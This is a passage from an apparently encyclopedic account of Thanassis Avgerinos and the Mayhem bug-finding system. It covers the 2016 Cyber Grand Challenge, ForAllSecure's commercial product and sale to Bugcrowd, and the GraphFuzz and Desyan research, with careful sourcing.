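| Deep Red | Rubeus | 251,759 |
| CodeJitsu | Galactica | 247,534 |
| Idaho | Jima | 246,437 |
| disekt | Crspy | 236,248 |

Mayhem won by 8,006 points, or about 3%, even though it had stopped working partway through the contest. ForAllSecure took the $2 million first prize.

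While watching the network traffic, the team noticed that Mayhem, which normally sent something every round, if only a decoy, was sending nothing. They asked DARPA to let them reboot it. DARPA checked its own equipment, found no fault, and refused. The programme manager, Mike Walker, said "sometimes that means autonomous systems fail." Rebert, the team captain, then had to give cheerful interviews on stage, because the audience was watching a delayed replay in which Mayhem was still doing well. The rest of the team assumed they had lost and started handing out the T-shirts they had brought.

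They never established the cause, partly because they had seen little reason to keep detailed logs for a one-time contest. The system seems to have fallen behind and begun submitting answers for rounds that were already over. One theory was that a disk in the main database was failing. Another was that the system had a fault that appeared only after many hours, longer than any rehearsal had run.

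Accounts also differ on how long Mayhem was out of action. Defense One (2016) reported about half of the rounds, while fuzyll says the last 30 or so. The round-by-round scores fit the longer estimate better, because after round 37 Mayhem never again scored more than an idle system would have. It might still have been running for some of that time without finding any exploits. Mayhem led Xandra by about 8,800 points after round 37, and Xandra narrowed the gap by only about 800 points in the remaining 58 rounds.

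Rebert attributes much of this to the scoring rules. Few exploits were being used late in the game, so a system that left its programs alone kept its full availability score and lost few security points. As the table's third line shows, a team that had installed no software at all could have finished third and won $750,000. Shellphish separately estimated that such a team would have scored 255,678 points, also enough for third. Both estimates are approximate because some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked against unpatched ones.

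Fuzyll thought this reflected the difficulty of the problem more than a badly designed game, which seems fair. Mayhem earned less than half of the theoretical maximum of 568,800. Still, it won in the first 38 rounds by attacking and patching better than the others, not through an accident of the rules. Doing nothing from the start would have left it more than 11,000 points short of its actual score.

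### Against human teams

The hacker conference DEF CON began the next day. The organisers of its annual capture-the-flag contest had built that year's event on the same platform so that the winning machine could take part. Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368, and the winner, Carnegie Mellon's Plaid Parliament of Pwning, had 113,555. Brumley notes that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days.

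Mayhem's final score is an imperfect measure of what it could do alone, because the contest put it at a disadvantage and it also had human help. The contest had about a dozen very hard programs, whereas the Cyber Grand Challenge had dozens of easier ones. The contest's records of network traffic also had the sender and receiver reversed. In Vamosi's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, Tyler Nighswander, who had worked on Mayhem and was now captain of the Carnegie Mellon team, says that people simply swapped them back. But Mayhem could not interpret the data. The rules allowed human help, and Rebert spent a night fixing the problem, after which Mayhem found several more crashes.

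One of Mayhem's exploits impressed the winners. It used a bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte just outside the permitted memory. Nighswander's team thought this was enough to crash the program but very hard to exploit further. George Hotz, known for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, was still working on it when Mayhem attacked the team with a finished exploit. The zero byte changed a saved address, so the program restored the wrong values to its variables, which let Mayhem attack the program in a second way. The team also copied some of Mayhem's patches. Several members had helped build the machine and knew that it did not hide back doors in them, as a human rival might.

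### What carried over to real software

The contest programs were small, needed no outside libraries, and were mostly compiled without the optimisations that make binary code hard to read. Each contained at least one deliberately planted bug. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compared the contest to DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which was held in the desert and whose entrants would have done badly in a city. They doubted that their patching method would work well on large programs, where it is harder to tell code from data.

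Bug finding transferred best from the contest to real software. In ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, a company engineer describes running Mayhem on objdump, a standard tool for inspecting binary code. Others had already fuzzed its core library heavily, and new bug reports had declined. In about 60 hours on one workstation, Mayhem found 12 more bugs, three of which corrupted memory and so might have let an attacker run code. This is a single program that the engineer chose, but it was a harder target than a contest binary with a planted flaw.

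ForAllSecure did not carry automatic patching over from the contest into its commercial product, and Mastilak wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet done it in the real world. The contest had supplied thorough functional tests for every program and an immediate score for each repair. The owner of an ordinary program has neither, and a bad patch can do far more harm there than losing a few points in a contest.

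### Avgerinos's part

Avgerinos was one of eight people on the team. A Carnegie Mellon photograph shows him with Brumley, Rebert, Nighswander, Williamson, John Davis, Ryan Goulden and Mastilak. Rebert led the team at the contest. Avgerinos is listed first on the 2018 article, but its seven authors are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't indicate what he contributed.

On their current university page, Avgerinos describes themselves as "the author of Mayhem". They have a strong claim to share that title, as second author of the 2012 prototype paper, first author of the veritesting paper, and a founder and developer at the company throughout the preparations. But Brumley's account and the podcast interviews both describe the competition system as the work of a group, and neither identifies which parts Avgerinos wrote.

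### DARPA's second contest

DARPA returned to the problem with the AI Cyber Challenge, whose winners it announced at DEF CON in August 2025. This time the systems worked on the source code of widely used open-source projects, with planted bugs, and could use commercial language models. The finalists found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities. Team Atlanta, led by researchers from Georgia Tech, won the $4 million first prize with a system that combined language models with fuzzing and symbolic execution. Trail of Bits, which had not reached the 2016 final, came second.

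## Product, sale to Bugcrowd and return to Athens (2016–2026)

ForAllSecure spent its $2 million prize turning the contest machine into a commercial product. A professional profile lists Avgerinos as the company's co-founder and vice president of engineering. The commercial version, which kept the name Mayhem, came out in 2019, according to Bugcrowd (2025), the security company that later bought ForAllSecure.

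### What the company kept

In ForAllSecure's own account, Brumley writes that the company soon realised it could not bring the whole contest system to market. Possible customers mostly wanted it to find defects, build test suites and check that a patch had not broken anything, not to write the patches. Brumley planned to add the missing parts over time, but the company had still not added patching by 2021. Patching was also the newest part for the group, which had never worked on it before the contest and had started from other people's papers. Brumley also set aside the system's offensive functions because he thought defence mattered more.

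The parts they kept needed a lot of engineering. DARPA had delivered every contest program in one standard form, for its own very simple operating system. Customers' programs could arrive in any form and have many dependencies, so the company had to build ways to import them and had to handle the complexity of a real operating system. The company limited the product to Linux.

By this time Brumley was making a commercial argument for testing binary code. Most security tools need the source code, so a buyer has to trust the vendor to run them and to fix what they find. He wanted buyers to be able to check a program themselves, and compared the results to crash-test data for cars.

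The same account overstates the group's research results. It says Mayhem discovered and proved each new vulnerability for $0.28 on average. In the veritesting paper, $0.28 was the average cost of finding a bug, and the group had confirmed working exploits for very few of the bugs.

### Soldiers, aircraft and image files

The first large customer was the US military. In 2017 ForAllSecure signed a contract worth several million dollars with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon group that tries to get new technology into the armed forces quickly. The Pentagon often lacked the source code for the mission-critical systems it needed to secure. The contract let ForAllSecure grow without giving up shares, and Brumley says the company remained profitable.

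Simonite reports in *This bot hunts software bugs for the Pentagon* that the unit tested the company by asking it to look for flaws in the control software of a commercial passenger plane that also has a military version. Mayhem found a vulnerability within minutes, and the manufacturer confirmed and fixed it. The Air Force, Navy and Army later used the tool, and in 2020 the Pentagon awarded ForAllSecure a $45 million contract to expand its use. According to Simonite, the governments of China and Israel had also offered the company contracts.

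Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies' websites, tried Mayhem on software that resizes images. David Haynes, a security engineer there, gave it a few sample photographs, and Mayhem altered them until it produced a jumble of grey and black pixels that crashed the program. Haynes said that most companies still made little use of fuzzing because the tools had to be carefully adapted to each target, and that Mayhem needed less adaptation. Cloudflare made it a standard part of its security testing. Mayhem also found a bug in OpenWRT, which runs on millions of networking devices, and two ForAllSecure interns used it to earn a reward from Netflix for finding a flaw in software that sends video from a phone to a television.

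These successes are hand-picked and don't show how often the tool ran for days and found nothing. Ruoyu Wang, who had competed against Mayhem in 2016 as a member of Shellphish, told Simonite that automation was already useful but could not help much with complex internet services. Wang's main complaint was that the tools of the time did not detect when they were stuck. A better tool would detect this and ask a person for help.

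### GraphFuzz

A fuzzer works most easily on a program that reads a file, because it can change the file. Libraries, which are collections of functions for other programs to call, are harder to test because many of the calls only make sense in a certain order. For example, a program must read from a file after opening it and before closing it. If a fuzzer calls functions at random, most of the crashes will come from its own misuse of the library. Programmers therefore write a small test program, called a harness, for each part of a library, and the fuzzer varies only the data that the harness passes in.

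Harrison Green and Avgerinos addressed this problem in *GraphFuzz*, which they presented at ICSE in 2022. Their tool represents a test as a graph in which each node is a function call and each edge carries an object from the call that produces it to a call that uses it. It also tracks each object's lifetime, from creation to destruction. It can then change the sequence of calls as well as the data and still use the library legitimately. For instance, it can replace one part of the graph with another that produces the same kind of object. A developer supplies a description of the available functions, though the tool can generate much of it.

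Green and Avgerinos tested GraphFuzz on Skia, the graphics library in Google's Chrome browser. Skia was a good target because Google had already tested it heavily, using harnesses carefully written by experts. GraphFuzz reached two to three times as much code as those harnesses on average and found new bugs. It found dozens more in four other open-source libraries.

### The sale to Bugcrowd

ForAllSecure raised at least $36 million. CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing* reports that $21 million of this came from a 2022 round led by New Enterprise Associates and Koch Disruptive Technologies. The company later renamed itself Mayhem Security, after its product.

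Bugcrowd announced on 4 November 2025 that it had bought the company, but did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the investors did well. Bugcrowd runs bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay independent hackers for the flaws they find. It planned to use Mayhem to test software during development and its hackers to test software already in use. CyberScoop's *Bugcrowd acquires Mayhem Security to advance AI-powered security testing* reports that all 11 employees moved across and that Brumley became chief AI and science officer. That was a small staff for a company with so much investment, and only three more people than the team that had won the contest nine years earlier.

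By then the product had expanded to test APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange requests, as well as code. It also monitored running applications to identify and remove third-party components that were risky or unused. This eliminates some vulnerabilities by deleting the code that contains them, which is much easier than repairing the code, as the 2016 system tried to do. The company had also begun to supply developers of large language models with training environments in which AI agents learn by running and breaking real software. A computer can score a crash automatically, which probably helped a bug-finding company enter this business.

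In its announcement, Bugcrowd described the whole product as AI but didn't explain how much of it depends on machine learning. Brumley had earlier described the product in terms of fuzzing and symbolic execution. Bugcrowd also named only Brumley and Avgerinos as founders. Brumley had previously named Rebert as a co-founder too, so the omission isn't evidence that Rebert played a smaller part.

### Two posts at once

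Avgerinos was teaching in Athens at least a year before the sale. *Διάλεξη 0* ("Lecture 0"; Avgerinos, 2024) is the opening lecture from that autumn's Introduction to Programming at the University of Athens, a course in C whose stated aim is to produce a junior software developer with prospects. To explain why programming languages exist, Avgerinos used an old joke about a programmer who is sent out for a loaf of bread, told to get a dozen if the shop has eggs, and comes back with twelve loaves. According to the slides, a good programming language does not allow such ambiguity. The slides also give four reasons to take up programming in 2024: it is flexible, intellectually demanding, at the forefront of developments, and "cool".

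By July 2026, Avgerinos's university page listed them as an assistant professor in the Department of Informatics and described ForAllSecure as "in my past". It did not mention a job at Bugcrowd. On the page, Avgerinos offered to supervise theses but warned that students would have to do much of the hard work themselves and would not finish in a couple of months.

Avgerinos appears to have a position at Bugcrowd. Nguy's *Dr. Thanassis Avgerinos* (2025) added them to the company's leadership pages 17 days after the sale. In 2026 Bugcrowd's *An Experienced Leadership Team* still listed them, as vice president of AI engineering. The biography there describes them as co-creator of Mayhem's core technologies and holder of four patents, but doesn't mention the University of Athens. It also lists their American degrees as computer science, while Avgerinos lists them as electrical and computer engineering.

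Avgerinos most likely holds both posts, and each employer's page describes only its own. It is unclear when they were appointed at the university or when they stopped running engineering at ForAllSecure. The two jobs probably overlapped before the sale as well.

### Desyan

In August 2025 Avgerinos returned to symbolic execution with two colleagues at the University of Athens. *DESYAN* (Diamantakis, Avgerinos and Smaragdakis, 2025) aims to combine it with value-flow analysis, which works out where data can travel in a program without running it. Value-flow analysis can cover a large program all at once, but it usually does little to check whether the conditions along a route can all be true together. Symbolic execution checks those conditions but leads to path explosion.

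Researchers often write value-flow analyses in Datalog, a language of facts and rules. Two simplified rules are enough to start working out which variables can refer to which objects:

```
PointsTo(x, object)  if  Creates(x, object)
PointsTo(y, object)  if  Copies(y, x) and PointsTo(x, object)
```

Suppose a program creates an order and stores it in a, then copies a to b and b to c. The first rule establishes that a refers to the order. The second rule adds b, and applying it again adds c. The engine stops when the rules produce nothing new. Eight such rules make up a realistic analysis of a whole program. Soufflé, a widely used open-source Datalog engine, runs them quickly because it stores the facts in tables and processes many of them together.

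Desyan extends Soufflé so that a rule can also consult Z3, an SMT solver. The heart of a symbolic executor then becomes one more rule, in which Π is the path formula:

```
Reachable(next, Π and c)  if  Reachable(block, Π)
                          and Branch(block, next, c)
                          and the solver can satisfy (Π and c)
```

A block is a stretch of code without branches, and c is the condition for moving from one block to the next. The engine can apply the rules in any order, so it may explore many functions of the program at once.

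Desyan also makes the solver's work easier. Suppose a path formula contains x₁ = s, x₂ = x₁ + 42 and x₁ + x₂ = 16, where s is the input. A solver may treat all three symbols as unknowns, but Desyan can mark x₁ and x₂ as abbreviations, which leaves only s to find. The 2010 paper on taint analysis and symbolic execution had used such abbreviations to keep formulas short, and in Desyan they also narrow the search.

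Another technique handles values that an attacker cannot choose. For example, a function may perform a sensitive action only if the user is the administrator. A solver asked how to reach that action will return the correct but useless solution in which the user is the administrator. The analyst wants to know whether an attack works whatever the user's identity, but SMT solvers are slow at questions about every possible value. Desyan instead replaces the identity with a single 256-bit constant that ordinary arithmetic would almost never produce. If no attack works for that constant, no attack works for every identity. If one does work, it very probably works for other identities too, though this is not a proof. In one small example, the substitution cut the solver's time from about 3 seconds to 0.03.

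Desyan has a second solver, written entirely in Datalog, for simple conditions. It applies the rules of algebra to an expression until it has derived everything that follows. This makes it predictable but limits it to short expressions of roughly ten terms and operators.

Diamantakis and two colleagues report two speedups, which measure different things. For the first, they ran the same points-to analysis on a standard set of Java programs in Desyan and in Formulog, an earlier system that also combines Datalog with SMT solving. Desyan was 7 to 26 times as fast on average, depending on whether the analysis was compiled and how many processor threads it used. This analysis needs no symbolic reasoning, and they acknowledge that the speed comes from Soufflé, so the result supports their choice to build on Soufflé more than it supports what they added.

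The other figure, 1.63, compares Desyan's own two solvers. The test used 189 smart contracts, which are programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, and an analysis that examines each branch condition separately. This keeps the solver queries short, but the analysis accepts some impossible paths. If a contract sets a fee to the smaller of two numbers, the analysis may conclude that the fee can exceed 200 while one of those numbers is below 100. The Datalog solver took 129.6 seconds per contract on average and finished all 189. Z3 took 218.1 seconds and failed on seven. These averages give a ratio of 1.68, slightly above the published figure. Z3 answered most queries quickly, but a few were very slow, including one that took about five seconds because it involved dividing 256-bit numbers.

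The third trial was a full symbolic executor for smart contracts, written in about 60 rules, or 500 lines. Its path formulas can have more than 100 terms and operators, far more than the Datalog solver can handle, so the executor uses Z3. Diamantakis and colleagues give an example formula but no running times or bug count.

They designed Desyan so that one analysis could switch between the solvers based on an expression's length. In the smart-contract test, to their surprise, they found no setting at which using Z3 helped. Each trial therefore did best with one solver or with none. Desyan makes it easy to write very different analyses on one platform, but its results don't yet include an analysis that gains from using both solvers together.
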